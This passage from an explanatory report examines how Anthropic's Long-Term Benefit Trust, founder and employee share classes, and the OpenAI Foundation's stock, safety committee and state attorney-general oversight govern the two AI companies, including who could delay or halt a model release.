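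The trustees also advise the board and managers on how to increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks. The managers can reject this advice, although they might hesitate to do so because the trustees can replace most of the board. Nearly all of the advice is private. One exception is the trust's commentary of about two pages at the end of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026).

### What the trust cannot do

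Anthropic's board and managers, not the trustees, hire the chief executive, approve the budget, set prices and decide when to release a model. Anthropic said in 2023 that it did not expect the trust to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy. Class T also has no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, such as a merger.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported that the trust can block important decisions. This probably overstates its power, since Anthropic and loops both describe a right to be notified and neither mentions a veto. The trust can stop a decision only by getting the directors to block it.

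Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who can say no when Anthropic's commercial interests conflict with its mission. Suppose the managers plan to release a model in two weeks, and the trustees learn that it could help someone make a biological weapon. The trustees could ask the board to postpone the release. If the board refused, they could try to remove the directors they had elected and choose new ones, who could then order a delay or dismiss the chief executive. The new directors would still have to decide for themselves, because they owe their duties to the company and can't simply follow the trustees' orders.

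All of this would probably take longer than two weeks, because the trustees would have to find as many as four suitable people willing to join a board during a crisis, and those people would need time to read the evidence. The trust is better placed to influence decisions in advance, by choosing directors who would want to hear about such a danger and would act on it. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. At Anthropic, that would depend much more on the sitting directors than on anything the trustees could do at the time.

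### The trustees from 2023 to 2026

Nine people have served as voting trustees.

| Trustee | Background when appointed | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | – |
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research organization | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 | April 2024 |
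| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global health nonprofit | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | – |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court justice | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | – |
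| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | October 2026 | – |

Matheny left to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. The trustees took more than a year to appoint anyone new. The trust has not had five trustees since December 2023, and for long periods it had only three. With three trustees, two people could presumably decide who sits on the board of one of the world's most valuable companies.

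The trustees' expertise also changed. Christiano was one of the best-known AI alignment researchers, and Matheny had worked on the security risks of new technology. Robinson came from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has long supported work on AI risk. By October 2026, the four trustees were specialists in global health, national security, economics and physics.

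Of the later appointees, Cuéllar probably had the most direct experience of AI policy. He had co-led California's working group on frontier AI models, as Anthropic (2026) noted when he joined in January. Seven months later, he left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

Cuéllar's move shows that a trustee can go on to a senior job at Anthropic, and other trustees might go easy on the company in the hope of getting one too. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar did so. A rule requiring trustees to wait a few years before working for Anthropic would reduce the risk, though it might also deter some good candidates.

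### The directors the trust elected

The trust elected its first director in May 2024 and its second a year later. It added two more in early 2026.

| Director | Background | Elected | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Co-founder and chief executive of the software company Confluent | May 2024 | May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | – |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | February 2026 | – |
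| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | April 2026 | – |

When Anthropic announced that Liddell was joining, it did not say who had appointed him, but loops concluded that the trust must have, since other shareholders had chosen the remaining directors.

Narasimhan's election gave the trust a majority of the board for the first time, with four of the seven directors. That majority lasted little more than a month. Kreps resigned in May (loops presumes because of a conflict of interest), leaving three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders. The charter at the time normally let the chief executive break a tie, so Dario Amodei could have decided whether to delay a model if the board had split evenly.

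The seat was still empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus in late October, 吕 reported. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by electing someone, so the vacancy doesn't show that Anthropic took power away from them. It does show that they can have the right to elect a majority without having one on the board. The prospectus says that the trust's directors will make up a majority of the authorized members of the board, a count that includes empty seats.

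### Whether the trust has been too slow

In 2025, some people who work on AI safety criticized the trust for not choosing a third director, although it had apparently been entitled to do so for almost a year. They also argued that trustees should treat governing Anthropic as their main job, perhaps full time. Two trustees, Shah and Fontaine, run other organizations.

An Anthropic employee replied that no deadline had passed and that it was fine to take a few months to find the right person. The employee, who had spent about a decade on nonprofit boards and related committees, thought many critics didn't understand how such bodies normally work. Another participant in the debate pointed out that a board may keep a list of people it could appoint in an emergency while it waits for a better candidate to sell shares in a competitor or finish another commitment.

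Anthropic met its public deadline, since the trust had its majority well before the four years ended. Careful recruitment is also a reasonable explanation for any one vacancy, but it is less convincing for almost three years without a full set of trustees, or for a board seat left empty while Anthropic was preparing its IPO. The critics mainly answered that ordinary corporate board practices would be far too weak for a company trying to build AI more capable than people. If they are right about the technology, leaving a seat empty for five months could matter a great deal.

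### Few specialists in AI risk

Mowshowitz writes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The prospectus lists AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise, but none of the four trustees serving when Anthropic filed it had made a career in that field. The directors the trust has elected come from software, entertainment, finance and medicine.

In its announcement of Fontaine's appointment, Anthropic said the trust's membership reflected AI's likely effects on global health, international security and democratic institutions. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said he would help the company anticipate AI's effects on workers and economies (Anthropic, 2026). She praised Stubbs for following evidence even when it contradicted his field's prevailing view. He belonged to one of the teams that discovered that the universe's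 expansion is accelerating, and he advises the US government on defense and technology.

The trustees' most important task is to choose directors, which calls for good judgment about people, and a former central banker knows how to make unpopular decisions under pressure from financial markets. But Anthropic's original example of the trust's purpose was to ensure that the company's leaders carefully evaluate models for catastrophic risks. Trustees without expertise in these evaluations can still press for careful ones, but they would struggle to tell a thorough evaluation from a superficial one. They would have to rely on experts, most of whom work for the company.

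Critics have suggested that the trust have its own experts. One proposal is for a member of Anthropic's alignment team to report regularly to the trustees, ideally as an employee of the trust so that Anthropic couldn't fire that person. Another is for the trustees to hire a full-time staff. Either would cost Anthropic very little compared with what it spends on compute, and would help the trustees know what information to request.

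### Whether the trustees are independent enough

Anthropic chose the first trustees, and they chose the next ones in consultation with the company. Only Shah remains of the original five, but every later trustee was appointed through a chain that began with Anthropic's board. Someone had to choose the first trustees, and a founder who wants careful ones may choose well. The risk is that trustees chosen this way will tend to trust the managers they are supposed to check.

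Some critics accept that the trust has considerable legal power but doubt that it has as much influence in practice. They suspect that Anthropic's managers have about as much say as the trustees over who joins the board. One critic suggested that the trustees tell the managers nothing about a candidate until after making their decision, but wasn't sure the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks. The proposal would also be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's practice of having the trustees consult the company.

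Press coverage after OpenAI's boardroom crisis suggested that directors elected by the trust would face much the same incentives as the other directors. The Anthropic employee objected that this confused duties with incentives. All directors have the same legal duties, but one elected by the trust is likely to have a very different financial stake from the chief executive's. Hastings, for example, was already a billionaire from Netflix, so he has less to lose than a founder whose fortune is mostly in Anthropic's shares.

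According to the same coverage, Anthropic's general counsel repeatedly told investors that what happened at OpenAI couldn't happen at Anthropic. Critics thought such assurances could weaken the trust, because its power depends partly on other people believing it might act. The trust is not known to have removed a director or publicly opposed the company's managers. That might mean the managers have listened to the trustees in private, or that the trustees have asked for little. Outsiders can't tell which, because Anthropic publishes almost nothing about the trustees' advice.

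### The unpublished trust agreement

For the trust's first three years, the public couldn't read the agreement that governed it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, but the terms for doing so were not public.

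loops tried to work out those terms from Anthropic's charter in early October 2026. The charter contained no way for shareholders to override the trust without its consent, so loops inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement. The charter also implied that the trust had joined a separate voting agreement, which in principle could have bound it to elect particular directors. loops argued that a company whose stated purpose is to benefit humanity should let people know who controls it, and called for Anthropic to publish both documents without waiting for its IPO.

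Anthropic filed the trust agreement as an exhibit to its prospectus on October 26, according to Rijo. The filing met the main demand for transparency, but it came only when Anthropic wanted to sell shares to the public. Investors, journalists and other labs can now check the company's descriptions of the trust against the legal text.

Five days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Kahn still described the trust as having the right to elect a growing share of the board and "eventually a majority". Anthropic says in the prospectus that the trust now generally has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors.

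The word "generally" matters because the prospectus discloses an exception for one of the trust's four directors, the "designated" director. When the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, a board committee can withhold approval and send the decision to an employee vote, as 吕 explains. The critics were therefore right to suspect that the trust's power over the board had limits that Anthropic's public descriptions hadn't made clear, though any who thought only stockholders' money could limit that power were wrong.

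## The founders' and employees' shares, and who can overrule the trust

Overruling a mission guardian means getting a result it opposes without persuading it. Suppose the charity for deaf people holds the share that elects most of Ines's board, and Tom still wants to charge $2,000 for a pair of hearing aids. He could try to:

- end the charity's power, if the charter lets 80% of shareholders cancel its share
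- rewrite its rules, so that it elects two directors instead of four
- block its appointments, if they need someone else's approval
- outlast it, by waiting until the people who run it give up or stop filling seats

Since the IPO, Anthropic's founders and employees have been in a better position to do these things than the investors early critics of the trust worried about.

### The worry that shareholders could change the trust

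When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it expected most changes to the arrangement to have the trustees' agreement. But it included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained seats on the board, but Anthropic didn't publish the percentages.

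The 2024 post suggesting that the trust might be powerless concentrated on these provisions. The critic argued that they could weaken the trust even if stockholders never used them, because trustees might never try to delay a profitable model if they expected stockholders to abolish the trust for it. The critic could think of no good reason to keep the percentages secret unless they would look bad, and suggested that Anthropic at least let an auditor read the agreement and publish an impression of it.

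Anthropic's general counsel said that year that Amazon and Google owned no voting shares, so they could not count toward a supermajority. That ruled out the two most obvious members of a coalition against the trust, but the public still didn't know who the voting shareholders were or how many of them it would take to overrule the trust.

Other replies defended the idea of an override. One participant pointed out that Congress can override a US president's veto, and nobody calls the president powerless. Another answered that a president has no effective veto when the other party has a disciplined supermajority. The disagreement was about how high the threshold was and how easily the voters could unite. Even the critic accepted that someone might need power over the trust in case it collapsed or did something illegitimate, and objected mainly to the secrecy.

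One commenter imagined an activist investor who buys enough shares to reach the supermajority, installs managers who care only about profit, and sells once the price has risen. The commenter suggested giving each shareholder votes equal to the square root of their shares. An investor with a million shares would then have 1,000 votes, while a hundred employees with 10,000 shares each would have 10,000 votes in total. A large investor could defeat this rule by spreading its shares over many funds, so someone would have to check who really owned them.

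Fortune (2026) reported in June, shortly before the IPO, that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could still terminate the trust. Fried and Reiter consider this right an advantage over OpenAI's structure.

### The founders' single share

Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes until 2026. In August the company was preparing to give them some, to help insulate them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. In September it asked its shareholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The investors who agreed were giving up influence, perhaps because they trusted the founders more than they trusted whoever might buy shares after the listing.

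The result was Class F, a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The Founder LLC holds the share. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the LLC's seven members are the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. Ben Mann is not a member, although Anthropic said it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder", according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026).

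Companies that want to keep founders in charge more often give them shares with several votes each. Suppose Ines holds 100 shares with ten votes each and the public holds 900 shares with one vote each. She has 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, or 53%. If she sells 20 of her shares and they convert to one vote each, she has 800 of 1,720 votes, or 47%, and loses control. A share like Class F would keep her at 50.1% of the votes no matter how many other shares she sold or the company issued.

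Anthropic's founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Together they own roughly 12.6% of the issued shares. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away as much as 98% and still have a say over Class F. If all seven gave away 98%, they would own about 0.25% of the company and control 50.1% of its general votes.

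A majority of the founders still in the LLC decides how to vote the share, which takes four people when there are seven members. The share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days, so the majority needed can shrink considerably before that happens. If four founders left and the Amodeis stayed, the two siblings could outvote the one other member and direct the 50.1%. 吕 reports that the founders can also choose to give up control ten years after the IPO.

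Class F has no vote on the four directors the trust elects. Popular AI rightly warns against adding the founders' votes to the trust's as if both were percentages of one total. Some decisions, such as selling Anthropic or dropping its public benefit status, need approval from the board and then from shareholders. The trust elects most of the board and the founders control the shareholder vote, so either the trust's directors or the founders could block such a plan.

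### The employees' vote

Anthropic gave employees other than the co-founders limited voting rights through Class E stock. Rijo reports that an employee who joins a competitor loses that stock.

Employees vote on the trust's choice of director only when the choice is for the designated seat and the board's nominating committee objects. The trust can fill its other three seats, or remove the designated director for misconduct, without asking the committee or the employees.

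The committee includes Daniela Amodei, a founder of Anthropic and its president. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder or group elects most of the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, and used the exemption to put her on the committee. The trust's power to elect most of the board therefore lets a founder help decide whether to challenge the trust's choice. But she is only one member, and boards normally appoint their own committees, so directors elected by the trust could try to change the membership before a dispute began.

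A good argument for asking employees is that they know more about Anthropic's models than almost anyone outside the company, and many joined because of its safety practices. If the trustees tried to install someone incompetent, employees might notice sooner than shareholders would. They could also side with the trustees against their own managers.

But Anthropic gave the choice of directors to trustees who own no shares so that money would not influence the choice. Most employees own shares, and they work for the managers whom the disputed director would oversee. An engineer with $1 million of stock would vote on whether to seat someone who might halve its price. 吕 points out that the structure seems to formalize the kind of staff power that helped return Sam Altman to OpenAI. As 吕 describes the procedure, employees can use it only to restrain the trust, and they get no similar vote on the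 directors whom the founders elect.

### Who can end the trust now

A right to end the trust survived the IPO, and ordinary shareholders hold it. 吕 reports that the trust continues until 85% of them vote to end it, or until the trust decides to withdraw and the board approves. 吕 describes these as the rules after the founders' control has ended, so it is unclear whether shareholders could also hold the vote earlier.

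For now the timing may not matter, because the founders' ordinary shares are probably enough to defeat such a vote. Anthropic has about 13.3 billion issued shares, and Amazon and Google hold 28% of them as non-voting Class N. That leaves at most 9.6 billion shares of Class A. If only Class A counts, the founders' fraction is at least:

7 × 240 million ÷ 9.6 billion ≈ 17.5%

They need just over 15% to block an 85% vote. If the count included Class F, they could block it with that share alone.

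The founders' pledges to charity would weaken this defense. After giving away 80% of their shares, they would hold only about 4% of Class A. The donated shares could still protect the trust if the charities opposed ending it or let the founders vote the shares, as two charities already let Amodei do. But the charities might also want a higher share price to fund their work.

Even without the founders, 85% is a high threshold. Buying 85% of Class A at the offer price would cost the activist in the 2024 scenario as much as $676 billion, and buying on that scale would push the price up. Persuading other shareholders would cost far less, but many small shareholders never vote. If the threshold applies to all outstanding shares, not voting has the same effect as voting to keep the trust.

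Shareholders would also struggle to weaken the trust by amending the charter. Under the charter in force just before the IPO, converting Class T into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several other classes, according to loops. Delaware law also requires the board to approve a charter amendment before shareholders vote on it, and generally gives a class of stock a separate vote on a change that would harm its special rights. The trust could therefore resist an amendment through its directors and by voting its own share.

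The trust's power to end itself is easier to overlook. It could do so with the approval of a board on which its own directors normally have the majority. Tired or discouraged trustees could agree to this without a hostile shareholder forcing them. Anthropic told investors that its plans for a future without Class T "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose even if someone with no duty to the mission obtained the Class T stock. The public's remaining protection would be the directors' duty to balance interests, which Delaware courts enforce very loosely.

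### Four cases on a board of seven

Suppose Anthropic has finished a profitable model and its full board of seven must decide whether to withhold it for a year. The four directors elected by the trust initially favor waiting, while the other three will vote as the people who elected them want.

| Case | Who fills the other three seats | Result of the board's vote |
|---|---|---|
| Outside investors unite against waiting | The founders | The model waits, by 4–3 or more |
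| The founders split | A majority of Class A votes | The model waits by 4–3, even if investors win all three seats |
| Fewer than three founders remain | A majority of Class A votes, over several years | The model waits by 4–3, unless shareholders end the trust |
| The trust tries to replace a director against the founders' wishes | The founders | It depends on which seat the director holds |

Outside investors would lose all three seats even if they all backed the same candidates. Class A shares have 49.9% of the general vote, but the founders own some of them, which leaves the other holders with at most about 41%. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter", though they could still sell their shares or sue. If the founders agreed with the trust that the model should wait, the board would vote 7–0 to wait.

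**The founders split.** If a majority of the remaining founders can't agree, Class F votes in the same proportions as Class A. Suppose 55% of Class A votes go to candidates who want to release the model. Class F then adds 55% of its votes, and those candidates win with 55% of the total. Seven founders can't tie on a yes-or-no question if all of them vote, but they can fail to form a majority if some abstain or support different candidates. Once one has left, the remaining six can split 3–3. After a split, investors would need to persuade only one of the trust's directors to control the board.

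**If fewer than three founders remain,** Class F disappears after 90 days, and ordinary shareholders elect the three directors. KSL reports that the board would then divide into three groups of similar size, with each director serving a three-year term. If each group included one of the three seats, investors could replace one of these directors each year. Companies once used such staggered boards to discourage hostile takeovers, but most large American companies now elect every director annually. The delay would give the trust time to respond if investors' views changed. It would not protect the trust from an 85% vote, which the departing founders might no longer be able to block.

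**The trust replaces a director.** Suppose one of the trust's four directors changes sides, so that the board favors release by 4–3. If that director holds one of the three ordinary trust seats, the trustees can elect a replacement without anyone else's approval and restore the majority for waiting. The founders could argue with the trustees in private but couldn't stop them.

If the director holds the designated seat, the nominating committee could refuse the removal and put it to an employee vote. If the employees kept the director, the model would be released. The trust might win that vote but lose a second one on the replacement, which would leave the seat empty and the board split 3–3. Before the IPO, the chief executive could normally break a tie. If that rule still applies, a vacancy would help the founders almost as much as a director who sided with them.

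Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. They can do so for only one of its four seats, but without that seat the trust can't outvote three united founder-elected directors. The trust and the founders each have full control over three of the seven directors. The seventh must be someone the trust wants and whom either the nominating committee or the employees will accept. In a serious conflict between the trustees and the founders, that director could decide whether the chief executive keeps his job.

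### Protection from investors and the risk of unchecked founders

Founder control directly addresses the danger that investors will replace a cautious board. Four people who have worked on AI for years can immediately refuse to support a shareholder's candidate, without depending on trustees to fill vacancies or read technical evaluations in time. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls its co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

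Giving the founders more votes offers much less protection if they want to move too fast. They run a company that competes with OpenAI and Google, and they believe a safety-minded lab can do more good at the frontier. The extra votes do nothing to reduce the pressure from rivals or from Anthropic's compute bills. The founders also have money at stake. A founder who gives away 80% of 240 million shares keeps stock worth about $4 billion at the offer price, and would lose about $400 million if the price fell by a tenth.

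Dual-class stock, which gives a small group more votes than its shares would normally carry, has become common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the IPO researcher Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Across all industries, the share was 41% of companies that went public that year, up from about 10% over the previous 45 years. Large investors have opposed these structures for years, but they also want to own the companies that use them.

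Ritter also found that technology companies that listed with dual-class stock since 1980 have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. So investors in founder-controlled technology companies have not, on average, had poor early returns.

Founder control may not have caused the better returns. A founder whose company many investors want to buy into can insist on extra votes, while the founder of a weaker company may have to accept one vote per share. Three years is also a short time to observe the drawbacks of a founder who can't be replaced, which may appear only when the founder's judgment declines or the market changes. And the returns measure only shareholders' gains, so we can't use them to judge whether these founders treated the public any better.

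Anthropic's founders have less power than founders of other dual-class companies, who can usually elect the whole board. They can fill only three of seven seats, and a board led by the trust's directors could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive against their wishes. Class F can't fill any of the trust's seats, so founder control did not legally replace the trust's power, though some observers had feared before the IPO that it would do so in effect. The practical effect of founder control is harder to judge. Trustees who want to oppose the founders now face a group that controls every general shareholder vote, runs the company day to day and has a colleague on the committee that can refer the trust's choices to the founders' own staff.

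The founders and the trust can each stop the other from selling the company or abandoning its public benefit status, so the structure is strongest when they disagree about a major change like these. It is weakest when they agree on something reckless, because between them they elect every director. If both decided to release a dangerous model to stay ahead of a rival, no other shareholder could vote them down. An outside investor who objected could only sell, complain or go to court.

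## The OpenAI Foundation's control of OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation, which is meant to protect OpenAI's mission, is the renamed nonprofit that started OpenAI in 2015, and it is older than the company it controls. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, designed their trust so that investors would accept it. When investors began asking for OpenAI to become a more ordinary company, charity law already limited what the nonprofit's directors could agree to.

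### What a charity may do with its property

A charity has no owners. If the charity for deaf people closed, its directors would have to pass its money on to a similar cause, whereas the shareholders of Ines's company would divide whatever remained after it had paid its debts. The charity's directors also can't give its property to friends or investors. If they sell something, such as the share that elects Ines's board, they have to get a fair price and spend the proceeds on helping deaf people.

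OpenAI's founding documents state its purpose as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity" and rule out private gain, as Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* pointed out in April 2025. Few of those beneficiaries could sue over a breach, so the law leaves enforcement to state attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case everyone. California's attorney general supervises charities that operate or hold assets in the state, even if formed elsewhere. OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit based in San Francisco, so both attorneys general oversee it.

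No attorney general supervises Anthropic's trust. Only the company and certain stockholders can enforce it, and stockholders, unlike an attorney general, could lose money on their shares.

State attorneys general also enforce consumer law, which lets them investigate OpenAI as they could any other company, without relying on charity law. In June 2026, 42 of them were investigating how OpenAI treats its users, their data and children, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026).

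### The plan to end nonprofit control

From 2019, the nonprofit managed OpenAI's for-profit arm directly. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending this arrangement. A new public benefit corporation would "run and control" the business, while the nonprofit would own some of its shares and spend the money from them on health care, education and science. The nonprofit would reportedly have received a stake worth about $30 billion.

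Not For Private Gain, a campaign by former OpenAI employees and AI safety advocates, argued that no sum could justify giving up control of OpenAI, because that control was the charity's most useful asset. The charity's purpose is to make sure AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it, and the campaign argued that controlling a leading AI company serves this purpose in a way that grants to schools and hospitals can't. OpenAI's managers replied that they needed to issue conventional shares to fund the mission.

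Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had been reviewing OpenAI's plan since October 2024, and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, was also investigating it. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the part of the plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. OpenAI (2025) told Bonta that its board had decided this after "serious deliberation", consultation with civic leaders, and talks with both attorneys general. Jennings credits "engagement and prompting" by the two offices.

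Her account is believable because OpenAI's deadline gave some power over the company to the attorneys general as well as to investors. Half of SoftBank's funding round depended on a restructuring by the end of the year, and a lawsuit from either state could have lasted much longer than that.

The new plan didn't satisfy the critics. Not For Private Gain objected that the company's directors would no longer have to put the mission first, because a PBC only requires them to balance it against other interests. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged both states to reject the plan, arguing that the whole enterprise had clearly operated as a for-profit business since at least November 2023.

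The attorneys general used the following months to negotiate. While they did so, they wrote to OpenAI that deploying AI safely was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that they would enforce this, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. In late October they agreed not to object to the recapitalization, on about twenty conditions. California put its conditions in a contract, California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which neither side can end without the other's consent. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with what came before:

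| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | Only its votes as a minority shareholder | Appoints the company's directors and can halt releases |
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Right to govern AGI | Nonprofit | Not mentioned | No separate right |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above investors' caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

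The nonprofit therefore kept much more control than OpenAI had first proposed, but less than it had before. Not For Private Gain called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal but still thought it contrary to the charity's mission.

### Appointing and removing the company's directors

The Foundation's power comes from its Class N stock in OpenAI, which is unrelated to Anthropic's non-voting Class N stock. As long as the Foundation holds its OpenAI stock, only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, and OpenAI's *Our structure* states that it can do so at any time.

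Other shareholders can remove directors too, although the attorneys general's published conditions don't mention it. According to Not For Private Gain, they need two-thirds of the vote and can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months. When the recapitalization closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes no, the others need about 90% of the remaining shares:

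66.7 ÷ 74 ≈ 90%

Investors could not remove a director without Microsoft's support. If they did remove one for being cautious, the Foundation would choose the replacement, so investors could not install a reckless director.

The Foundation also has real vetoes, which Anthropic's trust lacks. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell itself or its material assets, amend its governance guidelines, or issue more Class N stock. It also needs approval to issue most new stock that would vote on directors. If OpenAI's managers agreed to sell the company to Microsoft, the Foundation could block the sale without replacing anyone.

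### The mission-only rule on safety

OpenAI's charter requires directors to consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety and security. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". This is much stricter than Delaware's usual rule for PBCs. In the earlier example of a model that could earn $5 billion in six months but might help criminals break into hospitals' computers, OpenAI's board may not count the $5 billion as a reason to release the model, though an ordinary PBC's board could.

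Directors could still consider revenue as a means to the mission. A director who believes humanity is safer with OpenAI ahead of its rivals could vote for release because losing $5 billion would weaken OpenAI. A court would struggle to tell this reasoning from a wish to please investors, especially since OpenAI has said for years that it needs large amounts of capital to fulfill its mission.

The rule also depends on what counts as safety and security, which the charter doesn't define. The rule clearly covers withholding a dangerous model, but it's less clear whether it covers cutting the testing budget or putting advertisements in a chatbot for teenagers. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where OpenAI's commercial interests might also conflict with its mission.

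The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board oversees these decisions. It can require the company to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models", even if a model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The California memorandum also requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over what the company does on safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, is not allowed to be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives everything its directors receive.

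On paper, this committee is the strongest safety body at either OpenAI or Anthropic, since Anthropic's trustees can stop a release only through the directors. But neither the contract nor the 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority is public, so outsiders can't tell how far its power extends.

### Notice to the attorneys general

The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to:

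- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a charter amendment that would end its sole right to appoint directors or materially weaken its Class N rights
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The notice must contain all material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study it. Delaware's attorney general must also receive advance notice of significant changes in governance.

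Notice is weaker than a veto, since a state that objected would have three weeks to persuade the Foundation or prepare to go to court. If it sued, it would have a good chance of delaying the change, because few buyers want to close a deal that a state is suing to undo.

The memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the Class N stock. Surrendering it outright would probably count as a change of control and so require notice, though the list of events requiring notice doesn't mention surrender by name. Like Anthropic's trust, the Foundation could end the arrangement meant to protect the mission, but its directors, unlike the trustees, would have to defend that decision to a public official.

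That official may have mixed motives, because a state that wants a company to stay has some reason to avoid a fight with it. The memorandum opens with several paragraphs on the jobs and tax revenue OpenAI brings to California, and its first condition keeps both headquarters there. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) presents that promise as one of the main gains, alongside safety and the protection of charitable assets.

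### Nine directors on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors, all but Kolter and Paul Christiano, also sit on the company's board. The Foundation's most important power is to remove the company's directors, so nine of the 11 people deciding on a removal could be voting on themselves or on fellow board members.

If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, a motion needs six votes, so the two independent directors can't pass or block one alone. They would need the votes of four of the other nine directors to replace the company's board.

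Kolter and Christiano have more influence on the safety committee. If it has five members and approves releases by majority vote, they would need one ally to stop a model. That ally would also sit on the company's board, as all the other committee members do.

Dismissing OpenAI's chief executive is harder than it used to be. A simple majority of the nonprofit's board was once enough, and in 2023 that board briefly dismissed Sam Altman. Bylaws adopted in October 2025 require the votes of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, according to an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and expert witness for Elon Musk, reported in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). Altman is the only employee on the nine-member board, so six of the other eight directors would have to vote to dismiss him, and three could block it. The Foundation could first replace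 directors who opposed the dismissal, but that would take a majority of the Foundation's own board.

OpenAI defends the overlap between the two boards as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and advance the mission and commercial success together. The argument has some merit, since Anthropic's trustees may not know what information to ask for, whereas nine of the Foundation's directors already see the company's plans. But those nine also helped approve the plans, and they must balance profit and mission on most questions as company directors while serving the mission as Foundation directors. The memorandum addresses this difference in duties with a yearly training session, taught partly by the company's own compliance chief.

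Several directors also do business with OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026) counted commercial ties to OpenAI or its market for six of the ten directors serving before Christiano joined:

- Altman has invested in several of OpenAI's partners and suppliers.
- Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
- Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a large OpenAI customer.
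- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers.
- David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run the banks Nubank and BNY, which are also customers.

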